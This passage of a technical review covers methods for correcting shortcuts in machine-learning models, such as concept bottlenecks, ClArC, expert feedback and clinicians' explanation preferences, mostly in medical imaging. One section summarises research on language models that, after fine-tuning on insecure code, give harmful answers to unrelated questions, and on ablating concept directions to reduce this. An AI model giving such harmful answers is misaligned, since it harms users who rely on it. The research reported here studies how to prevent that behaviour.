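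The order in which experts correct concepts matters because they have little time. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared rules for choosing which concept to correct next and found that their performance varied with the effort a correction takes, the model's training method, and the data.

### Corrections that outlast one patient

Setting the spur score to 0 changes one patient's grade but leaves f and g unchanged. The model will repeat the mistake on the next X-ray with the same artefact, so the radiologist will have to correct it again.

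*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory to the model. When someone corrects a case, the memory stores the correction together with the case's encoding, which is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer of g. For each new case, the software finds the nearest stored encoding and applies its correction if the distance is below a threshold. A higher threshold applies corrections to more cases, including less similar ones, so Steinmann and colleagues choose the highest threshold that does not reduce accuracy.

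The memory changes how the system treats future cases without changing the weights of f or g. The alternative is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the corrected cases. The table gives the accuracy of the final prediction. For the digits, the concept is the digit in the image, and the label is whether it is odd or even.

| Test images | Corrections not reused | Memory | Fine-tuning |
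|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, with added blur, noise and similar changes | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, one of them rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, with colour as a shortcut | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

When the memory found a similar case, it usually fixed the prediction, raising accuracy on those bird photographs from 5.0% to 88.7%. The test was easy, since the memory held corrections to the unaltered versions of the same photographs, but the overall gain of 4.3 points implies that it found a similar case for only about one photograph in twenty.

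Fine-tuning did much better on the coloured digits. That fits how the methods work, since a shortcut can affect any image, while the memory only helps with images close to a stored mistake. But fine-tuning a large model after every batch of corrections takes a lot of computation and is hard to undo. With the memory, an engineer can find and delete a radiologist's correction that turns out to be wrong, but until then the software will apply it to every similar patient. Steinmann and colleagues did not test this risk, because their corrections were simulated and always right.

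The memory can also flag cases for an expert to check when they resemble earlier mistakes. On the coloured digits, this ranked a wrong prediction above a right one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for a ranking based on the model's confidence. The advantage nearly disappeared on data without a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide to which predictions need checking.

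### Concepts that carry hidden information

The numerical value a model predicts for a concept can contain information about more than that concept, a problem researchers call concept leakage. For example, a skin cancer model might give "irregular border" a value of 0.9 when the photograph contains a ruler and 0.8 when it does not. A dermatologist reads both values as "irregular border" and finds nothing to correct. But f, which predicts the diagnosis from the concepts, can learn that 0.9 means melanoma and 0.8 means benign, so the diagnosis still depends on the ruler.

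*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) makes a broader objection. It uses attribution methods to check which parts of the input the concepts depend on, and concludes that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Leakage also makes corrections backfire. If the dermatologist changes 0.8 to 1 to confirm the irregular border, f responds as though a ruler had appeared. Koh and colleagues saw a failure that may have a similar cause when they trained f and g together on a loss that combined label errors and concept errors. When they gave the concept errors too little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grade slightly less accurate.

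The simplest remedy is to train the two parts separately. If f learns only from the values that experts recorded, it cannot learn to use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. Steinmann and colleagues train their models this way so that corrections will work. Separate training loses some accuracy when nobody corrects anything. On the birds, it gave an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. On the knees, the separately trained model started slightly behind but had the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten concepts. A hospital should therefore choose partly by how often its doctors will make corrections.

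Separate training does not help if the list of concepts is too short to predict the label. Koh and colleagues suggest adding a side channel, a direct route from the input to the prediction, to carry information the concepts leave out. This removes one reason for the concepts to carry extra information, but it also makes corrections less effective, because information about a bone spur can also reach the prediction through the side channel. Steinmann and colleagues mention two redesigned models, GlanceNets and concept embedding models, as attempts to reduce leakage.

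A bottleneck may also reduce reliance on shortcuts, even if it does not prevent it. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is hard to predict from the background. This explanation would not apply to a shortcut that is correlated with the concept itself.

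### Concept labels that differ by skin tone

Skin tone can be that kind of shortcut. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) audited SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin photographs labeled for 48 concepts. They removed near-duplicates and compared the labels on dark and light skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked erythema, or redness, were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If annotators marked it in half of the light-skinned patients with some disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skinned patients with that disease. The odds that they had marked hyperpigmentation, or darkened skin, were 6.2 times as high on dark skin.

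A concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new photographs, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema (redness), though it never received the patients' skin type. A doctor reading its concepts would see erythema reported less often for dark-skinned patients with the same disease, and might not spot the error in the photograph either.

Annotators probably missed some of the redness, because it is harder to see on dark skin. Li and colleagues could not confirm this, because their check against dermatologists' captions had only 109 usable images and the dermatologists had worked from the same photographs. Some of the difference in pigmentation may be real, since inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin.

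Three standard methods for finding wrong labels did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried them on photographs whose captions mentioned redness but whose labels did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while ranking the photographs by how common erythema was in each disease scored 0.72. All three methods depend on a model trained on the labels being checked, and a model that has learned to miss redness will reproduce the errors in those labels. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the labels across skin tones before training, and telling annotators that erythema on dark skin often looks violet or dusky.

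### Finding a concept in an ordinary network

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, but a concept may still show up in the activity of their neurons. For each image, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. If the points for images with rulers tend to lie on one side of the points for images without them, a direction in this space represents rulers. To find it, researchers need only label each image as having a ruler or not. Such labels take much less work than drawing masks, and they also work for concepts like brightness or skin tone.

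The usual method was to train a simple classifier to separate the two groups of images and take its weights as the direction. Dreyer and colleagues found that this often gives the wrong direction, and an example with two neurons shows why. Suppose neuron 1 responds to rulers and to the lighting, while neuron 2 responds only to the lighting. The best way to detect a ruler is to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the lighting, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding a ruler to a photograph changes only neuron 1, so the true direction is (1, 0). Dreyer and colleagues calculate it differently:

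h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here a(x) is the layer's activity for image x, t is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not, and a bar marks an average. The vector h has the same direction as the average activity for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. If the lighting is the same on average in both groups, this direction is (1, 0). In controlled tests, the team added an artefact to images and measured how the activity changed. The average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with h and below 0.6 with the classifier-based directions, where 1 means that two directions match.

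*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that the images should all have the same diagnosis. Otherwise, if most of the images with rulers show melanomas, the direction will include signs of melanoma.

A newly discovered shortcut has no labels yet, so Pahde and colleagues start with a few examples, compute a direction from them, and rank the other images by how far they lie along it. A person reviews the top of the list and corrects the labels, and the software computes a better direction.

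### Removing or penalising the direction

Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, is a family of methods that act on such a direction. P-ClArC removes the concept by replacing the activity a with

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average activity for images without the concept. With v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 3), an image at (5, 2) moves to (1, 2). Every image now has the same value along v, so the later layers cannot use that value to tell images apart.

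A-ClArC sets every training image's activation along the concept direction to the value typical of images that contain the concept, then fine-tunes the later layers so that they stop relying on it. RR-ClArC leaves the activations unchanged and fine-tunes the network with an extra loss term, (∇ₐf · h)², which is the squared sensitivity of the output to movement along the concept direction h. This term penalizes reliance on a concept, just as the gradient penalty penalizes reliance on marked pixels.

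Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods on the brightened hand X-rays and on skin lesion images with a barely visible pattern in the pixel values. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network, VGG-16, on images without and with the shortcut.

| Method | X-rays, normal | X-rays, brightened | Lesions, normal | Lesions, hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8% | 49.8% | 76.2% | 34.9% |
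| Penalty on marked pixels | 78.8% | 49.8% | 76.7% | 42.8% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% | 77.4% | 75.1% | 49.0% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% | 69.0% | 75.2% | 49.5% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 57.0% |

Removing or penalising brightness almost eliminated the problem on the X-rays. The hidden pattern was harder to correct, and the best method recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

Removing a shortcut can also destroy useful information, because a network may use overlapping directions for the shortcut and the disease. In another network, EfficientNet, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on normal skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC reduced it only to 78.7% and raised accuracy on lesions with the hidden pattern from 62.9% to 75.6%. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network may also use overlapping directions for lesion colour and natural variation in skin tone, which would make skin tone hard to remove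 safely.

RR-ClArC can also limit a correction to one class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, so that a network learned to recognise tench by the timestamp. P-ClArC and A-ClArC made the network ignore all timestamps, and it became worse at recognising digital clocks. RR-ClArC let the team penalise the timestamp for the tench class alone. Whether a concept is a shortcut depends on the task, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also argues. For example, the water behind a bird is a good basis for identifying its habitat but a bad one for identifying the type of bird.

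### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under conditions closer to those of a small hospital. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. Each group that broke the shortcut's pattern had only eight training images and two validation images.

They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which does not need a direction. A generative model alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This resembles CAIPI's counterexamples, except that the software finds the shortcut and the person only judges the result. In the study, a second network trained on unbiased data took the expert's place.

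The table shows accuracy averaged equally over four groups, such as healthy and cancerous tissue from each of two hospitals, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. The percentages in the first column show how often the shortcut matched the label in the training data.

| Task and shortcut | No correction | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer tissue, hospital's colour cast (98%) | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
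| Breast cancer tissue, hospital's colour cast (74%) | 75.4% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size (82%) | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Blond hair, gender (98%) | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, gender (74%) | 76.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the study's nine datasets, and RR-ClArC usually came second. Of the three methods, only P-ClArC improved the average on every dataset.

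The ClArC methods' average results for gender look poor. In the 98% version, RR-ClArC hardly changed average accuracy but raised accuracy in the worst group from 38.2% to 55.8%, so the other groups must have lost accuracy. Gender is harder to correct than a colour cast because a network can detect it from many features, such as hairstyle, beard and make-up, and eight images are unlikely to cover them all.

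These figures also depend on someone having correctly labelled the shortcut in every image. Delzer and Bender tried to replace this manual labelling with SpRAy, a method that groups images by the similarity of their heatmaps. It worked well only for a simple artificial shortcut. For gender, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead, and the labels were too poor to use. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels scored 68.8%, worse than no correction.

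Choosing the settings was just as difficult. RR-ClArC is sensitive to the choice of layer and the strength of the penalty, and with two validation images per rare group, a bad setting can look good by chance. Dreyer and colleagues' strong results therefore show what the method can do with enough labelled data, which a hospital may not have for a rare group of patients.

Other recent work tries to reduce the need for labels or make removal more complete. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for biased concepts without using bias labels and suppresses them when the model is in use. This improved measures of fairness on some datasets but had mixed results on coloured digits. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that neurons can also respond to the absence of a concept. For example, a network might treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which a correction aimed only at visible patches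 could overlook. On skin lesion images, correcting for both presence and absence worked better than correcting for presence alone.

### Removing features from language models

The same operation works on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *No Training Wheels* (2025) computes a direction from the difference between two groups' average activity and removes that direction from a transformer while the model is in use. The person still has to know what the unwanted concept is and have examples of it.

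*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method in which a person judges which of the model's own features are irrelevant. SHIFT finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns.

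The researchers tested the method on a classifier that used a small language model to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The researchers looked at the features that most affected the classifier's output, each shown with the passages that activated it most strongly. They marked the features related to gender, and the software set these to zero.

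On biographies with an equal mix of men and women, accuracy rose from 62% to 88% overall and from 24% to 76% in the worst group. Retraining the classifier with the gender features still switched off brought overall accuracy to 93%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT used no examples of male nurses or female professors, which the ClArC methods would have needed to separate gender from profession.

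In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) removed concepts during training. They tested this mainly on models that give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. In one version of the method, the researchers compared a model's activity before and after this fine-tuning, found the main directions of change, and read the passages that activated each one. They then selected the directions that seemed related to the unwanted behaviour.

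They then fine-tuned the original model again on the same code, removing those directions from its activity throughout training. Training could not reduce the loss by using the removed directions, so it had to change the model in other ways. When the researchers later used the model without removing anything, it gave about a tenth as many harmful answers as a model with ordinary fine-tuning and performed about as well on the coding task.

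In both experiments, judging the features was easier than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers already knew what problem they were looking for.

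## How reliable people's corrections are

Most of the corrections described so far came from a program or a ready-made mask and were always right. A dermatologist reviewing heatmaps will sometimes miss the ruler, outline it badly, or mark a relevant area as irrelevant, and the training methods follow wrong corrections as closely as right ones.

### Editing a classifier's words

The most encouraging results with real people come from text, where a correction can be as simple as deleting a word. EluciDebug, a prototype from 2015, sorts emails into hockey and baseball and displays the words it relies on as a bar chart. A user can add a word, remove one, or drag its bar up or down, which its designers call explanatory debugging. The classifier estimates how likely each word is to appear in a hockey email:

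Pr(word | hockey) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word appears in the hockey emails labelled so far, and p is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally 1. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total, and "goalie" appears once. The probability for "goalie" is 2/50, or 4%. If the user drags the bar for "goalie" up until p is 11, the probability rises to 12/60, or 20%. New labels would increase F and gradually weaken the effect of this edit, so the software rescales p to keep the user's influence constant.

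The designers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled emails. Of these, 37 could only label emails, and 40 could also see and edit the words. The second group labelled fewer emails (47 on average, against 182), but their classifiers had a higher average F1 score (0.85, against 0.77). This score combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The second group also understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, against 10.4 for the first group.

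That comparison restricted the classifiers to a short list of words. When the designers rebuilt them using every word in the labelled emails, the classifiers from people who had only labelled scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Labelling a sports email takes seconds, so labelling four times as many is a reasonable alternative to editing words. This is harder for moles, because a reliable label may need a biopsy. More labels also would not stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut that agrees with those labels.

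*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of emails to separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of giving feedback. It reports two experiments of 180 people each, one with a weak classifier and one with a strong one. Everyone reviewed 20 emails. Some people corrected the labels, some named the three most useful words in each email, and some gave no feedback. Half of each group saw the words that the classifier relied on.

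The researchers later applied each person's feedback to the classifier. On average, labels raised the weak classifier's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. The strong classifier started at 94.4% and gained 0.7 points from labels and 1.4 from words. Seeing the explanation changed these results by less than 0.2 points. People probably supplied what they already knew about sport, which didn't require knowing how the classifier worked. About 77% of the words they named for the weak classifier were not among its top three.

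### When the person is unsure too

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, which is harder than telling hockey from baseball. They analysed results from 36 people, who each labelled 20 cases for an early version of a model and 20 for a late one. A third of them saw only the details of each case, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of the five features that influenced it most.

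The explanations did not significantly change how much the model improved. With 12 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. The software also retrained the model on the labels alone, so people's comments on the explanations could not improve it.

Showing people an explanation with the model's prediction, rather than the prediction alone, improved the labels given by those who had done well in practice trials. It worsened the labels given by those who had done badly, because they accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. If a hospital asks junior staff to check explanations, their corrections could therefore repeat the model's mistakes.

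People made 258 comments on the explanations, and about 45% contained nothing a developer could use, often just agreement or disagreement. The most common useful comments, 81 in all, were requests for a feature to count for more or less, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Another 28 were requests to remove a feature, add one or reverse its direction. Ten were about how features combine, for example that working hours matter less in farming. CAIPI and the gradient penalty accept only a statement that an input is irrelevant, so they could use only a small part of this feedback. A few comments showed that people were confused by the chart, which is a reason to clarify the explanation rather than change the model.

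Only one comment named a feature that was missing from the chart. People mostly react to what an explanation shows, so they are unlikely to report something important that it leaves out.

### Marking a region, and the order of cases

With images, researchers can compare a person's correction with the true region. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a model had found a face. The model was fictitious, and 60% of the boxes were right. People had six seconds to confirm or move each box. Their final boxes covered about 76% of the face on average, 88% in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones.

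Pesenti and colleagues call this feedback generally satisfactory, but the boxes would have covered 65% of the face on average if nobody had touched them. The right boxes covered the whole face, and the wrong ones covered a quarter of it or none. People raised the average coverage of the wrong boxes from about 13% to 69%, but they lowered that of the right boxes to 80% by moving some they should have left alone. The blur and the time limit made mistakes more likely than in an unhurried review. Even so, a method that treats every edit as an improvement would make some correct explanations worse.

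The experiment mainly tested for order effects, in which the sequence of cases influences people's judgements. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a model do well at first relied on it too much, and people who saw it fail at first underestimated it. But those participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct anything, so it was unclear whether the same would happen in explanatory interactive learning.

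Pesenti and colleagues gave one group most of the wrong boxes in the first half, another group most of them in the second half, and a third an even spread. Average coverage of the face was 76%, 76% and 75%, respectively. Seeing most of the errors early made people slightly less willing to go along with the model. This effect was clearest in hard photographs with a wrong box, where the early-error group's boxes overlapped with the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

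In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone. Coverage of the face in the second session was 78% in all three groups, and for wrong boxes it ranged only from 68% to 70%. People's agreement with the model did not differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness in either experiment.

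The order of cases therefore seems a minor problem, at least for quick visual judgements by people who know when the model has changed. Software can also easily shuffle the cases within a session. Choosing cases that people can judge well matters much more, because the difference between easy and hard photographs was about 26 points, several times larger than any order effect.

### Marking what to ignore or what to attend to

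People have limited time to give feedback, so it matters which kind of mark improves the model most. *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) compared two kinds on clothing images with small decoy squares in the corners. One marked the square for the model to ignore, and the other marked the clothing for it to attend to. The squares were either in random corners or in the same place for every image of a class. The overlap score below measures how closely the Grad-CAM heatmap matches the clothing, where 1 is an exact match.

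| Measure | No marks | Attend to clothing | Ignore square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, random corners | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Overlap, same place within a class | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, random corners | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy, same place within a class | 88.0% | 84.5% | 86.2% |

Marking what to ignore was more effective at moving the heatmaps onto the clothing, but both kinds of mark made the classifier slightly less accurate. Hagos and colleagues think the better heatmaps justify the lower accuracy. That is doubtful if the goal is a better classifier, especially since the heatmaps hardly overlapped with the squares even before correction (0.05 at most).

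The study used perfect masks and did not measure how long annotation takes. Drawing round a small ruler should take less effort than tracing the irregular edge of a mole, so marking what to ignore is probably easier when there is one known shortcut. When there may be several, marking what to attend to is safer, because an outline of the mole excludes every shortcut around it, including any the annotator hasn't noticed.

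### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they have no reason to expect. They trained models on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. To check that a model relied on the tag, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the tag's class. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and required normal models to score below 10% for every shortcut.

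They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers compared heatmaps, scores for named concepts, lists of the most influential training images, and no explanation. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Only the concept scores helped, and only when people had been warned and the shortcut was visible.

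Part of the reason is that a heatmap explains one image at a time. On an X-ray without a tag, a model that relies on tags can produce much the same heatmap as a normal model. To expose the problem, an engineer has to choose a tagged X-ray and request the explanation for the class the tag indicates, which nobody would do without already suspecting the tag. Concept scores similarly require someone to name the concept beforehand. The gel in the sugar beet study was easier to find because it was under every leaf. By contrast, if a tag appears on 2% of X-rays, a doctor who checks 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none.

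The heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the model did not use. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare *post hoc* explanations and argues that some can reveal unknown shortcuts.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso argued in 2020 that letting the software choose the cases can make a model look better than it is. As Pesenti and colleagues summarise the argument, the selection favours items that are easy to learn, so people may come to trust the model too much. Choosing cases that the model is unsure about can also hide mistakes, because the model may be confident when it is wrong. For example, a melanoma model that relies on rulers will be confident about photographs that contain one, so the software will rarely select them. The dermatologist will see mostly photographs without rulers, with sensible heatmaps, and conclude that the model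 is sound.

The cases the software selects may also be the ones people find hardest. In Ghai and colleagues' study, 62% to 67% of people's labels were right for the early model, compared with 54% to 59% for the late one. Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting people start some of the interactions themselves. A dermatologist could then look up every photograph with a ruler, or review the melanomas the model was most confident about.

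### How giving corrections affects trust

The people who correct a model may also have to use it, so their opinion of it matters. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed 90 photographs from a simulated face detector, which made mistakes on 18 of them. One group only said whether each result was right. The other group also fixed the boxes around faces and believed that the detector would learn from this. The people who fixed boxes trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were small, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in perceived accuracy. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable.

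That design combined fixing boxes with believing that the detector would learn. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two in an experiment with 107 people, reusing some of the 2020 data. Believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think that the detector had got worse over time, but they did not trust it significantly less or rate it as significantly less accurate. These results make the 2020 finding less certain.

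Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a text classifier and asked some participants to choose the five words that best indicated the topic. This had no significant effect on trust either. Honeycutt and colleagues think that choosing words feels like sharing an opinion, while fixing a box feels like correcting a mistake. They did not vary the type of feedback within a single task, so another difference between the image and text tasks could explain the results.

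Smith-Renner and colleagues found the opposite effect with their weak classifier, which people trusted more when they could give feedback. Explanations lowered trust in it because they exposed its poor choice of words. People who had to name useful words for the strong classifier without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and feedback together.

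Many people also expected the weak classifier to improve by itself. Of the 60 who gave no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly classify an email it had previously misclassified. A doctor with the same belief might see a bad explanation and say nothing, assuming the fault will disappear.

### When experts disagree

None of these studies asked several medical experts to correct the same explanations. Two dermatologists may mark different parts of the same photograph because one was careless or because they disagree about what counts as evidence.

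The simplest way to handle disagreement among experts is to count votes. In the gradient penalty, engineers could set Aⱼ to the share of experts who marked input j, instead of 1 or 0. If two of three dermatologists mark the ruler, Aⱼ is 2/3. The penalty squares Aⱼ, so the ruler gets 4/9 of the full penalty. The model may then still rely on the ruler to some extent, which none of the three wanted.

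Votes can also have different weights. Suppose that experts make mistakes independently, that each recognises relevant inputs as reliably as irrelevant ones, and that both kinds of input are equally common. The best weight for an expert who is right with probability q is then log(q / (1 − q)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one expert of the first kind outvotes five of the second.

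Engineers can estimate q by mixing in cases with known answers, such as photographs with a planted shortcut. Honeycutt and colleagues used a simple version of this check, and excluded anyone who correctly judged less than 75% of the system's correct results or less than 75% of its errors. People's ratings of explanations may also help identify mistaken corrections. In Ghai and colleagues' study, participants tended to rate an explanation higher when they rejected a correct prediction than when they rejected a wrong one. The difference was only marginally significant, but it would be sensible to send a rejected prediction with a well-rated explanation to a second expert.

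Giving some experts' corrections more weight does not help when the experts all make the same mistake, such as overlooking redness on dark skin, because the weighted vote will still be wrong. Comparing corrections across groups of patients may reveal the mistake.

Corrections should also be easy to undo. EluciDebug has an undo button for edits to its words, and the concept memory described earlier lets an engineer delete a single correction. Before accepting a batch of corrections, engineers can train the model with and without them and compare the two versions on images with the disputed feature added or removed. They should not judge the result by the heatmaps alone, because training a model against its own explanations can make those explanations less informative. If experts disagree about whether a feature is medically relevant, engineers can use this comparison to check whether the model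 relies on it, but the experts need clinical evidence to settle the disagreement.

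## What clinicians ask for and what changes their decisions

Most clinicians will see a model's prediction during a shift, perhaps with an explanation, and have to decide what to do about a patient. Few will ever correct the model. Researchers have asked clinicians which explanations they want, and have separately measured what clinicians decide when they get one. Their preferences are fairly consistent, but are a poor guide to which explanations improve decisions.

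### What clinicians say they need

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The tool also lists the three factors that contributed most to the warning.

Ten of the 14 clinicians wanted to see trends in vital signs, such as a rising breathing rate, instead of isolated routine figures. The tool listed length of hospital stay as a factor, but a senior nurse pointed out that this added little because staff already know long stays are risky. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account, and six wanted the tool to show its level of certainty. Seven asked for short explanations that they could ignore.

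*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 15 German professionals, mostly cardiologists, about a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict when heart failure is about to get worse. Looking at a SHAP chart for one patient, they similarly asked for normal ranges next to the values and a view of how the values had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient.

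If a model receives only today's blood values, its SHAP scores cannot show whether an abnormal value is new or long-standing. Suppose two patients have the same high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, but one has had it for years and the other developed it this week. If their other values also match, their SHAP charts are identical, although the second patient is more likely to need urgent attention.

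Clinicians also want explanations they can act on. The cardiologists liked counterfactual explanations because a list of values that would lower the predicted risk looks like a list of treatment targets. Reading it that way is risky. One of the seven values, NT-proBNP, rises when the heart is under strain. Entering a lower number reduces the model's estimate, but a doctor still has to treat the strain. Haas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals need careful limits before anyone bases treatment on them. Some participants also misread alternative scenarios as steps to carry out in order.

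In the Australian interviews, clinicians most often wanted a tool that fits their own reasoning, and 12 of the 14 linked this fit to trust. Ten of the 15 heart specialists also said that the SHAP chart agreed with their view of the case. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful to the model, and a doctor may accept a wrong prediction because the reasons given sound medical.

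But agreement alone isn't enough for clinicians. Ten of the heart specialists complained that the explanations from Anchors, a method that states a prediction as an if-then rule, contained little of clinical relevance. Four of the Australian clinicians said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider their own view.

Rahman and colleagues also showed their participants two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same warning. This bothered them less than one might expect. Six said that accurate predictions mattered more than accurate explanations, and one nurse would take any warning seriously and check what was wrong. That makes more sense for an alarm, where the response is to examine the patient, than for a drug dose. One doctor trusted such tools to suggest whom to see first but not what to prescribe. Every warning in the interviews was correct, so the participants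 never had to decide whether a bad explanation meant a bad prediction.

### The formats they choose

When researchers offer clinicians several kinds of explanation, most choose a short list of feature scores. In one study, 12 of 15 heart specialists ranked SHAP feature scores first, ahead of counterfactuals and Anchors. Haas and colleagues suggest showing a quick overview first, with more detail for those who want it.

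In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 American nurses and physicians to judge feature attributions, counterfactuals and if-then rules for five patients at high risk of deterioration. Feature attributions raised their trust in the model the most. About 77% wanted to see only the few most important features, and 18 of the 39 wanted more than one kind of explanation together.

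Besides collecting opinions, Brown and colleagues asked participants to rank the five features they thought mattered most for each patient, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Participants changed an average of 0.81 places in the ranking after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Attributions had an advantage because they showed five to seven features, while the other two kinds averaged about four. The model flagged all five patients as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high risk, so the study could not test whether any of the explanations helps clinicians spot a false alarm.

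*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest preference. All 30 clinicians in the study preferred the tool with SHAP values, and they interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. However, the study's main outcomes were interpretation and self-reported understanding, not whether clinicians diagnosed sepsis more accurately.

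### Nurses, doctors and specialties

In the study by Brown and colleagues, physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change. The researchers suspect this is because physicians choose diagnoses and treatments, so an explanation can influence what they do next, whereas nurses more often follow protocols that an explanation will not alter. The researchers also cite earlier work by Barda and colleagues, in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly. However, a participant's role had no significant effect on how much the explanations raised trust.

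Preferences also differ by specialty. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian doctors predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. The five infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. The five emergency doctors chose SHAP 44% of the time and a decision tree 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use.

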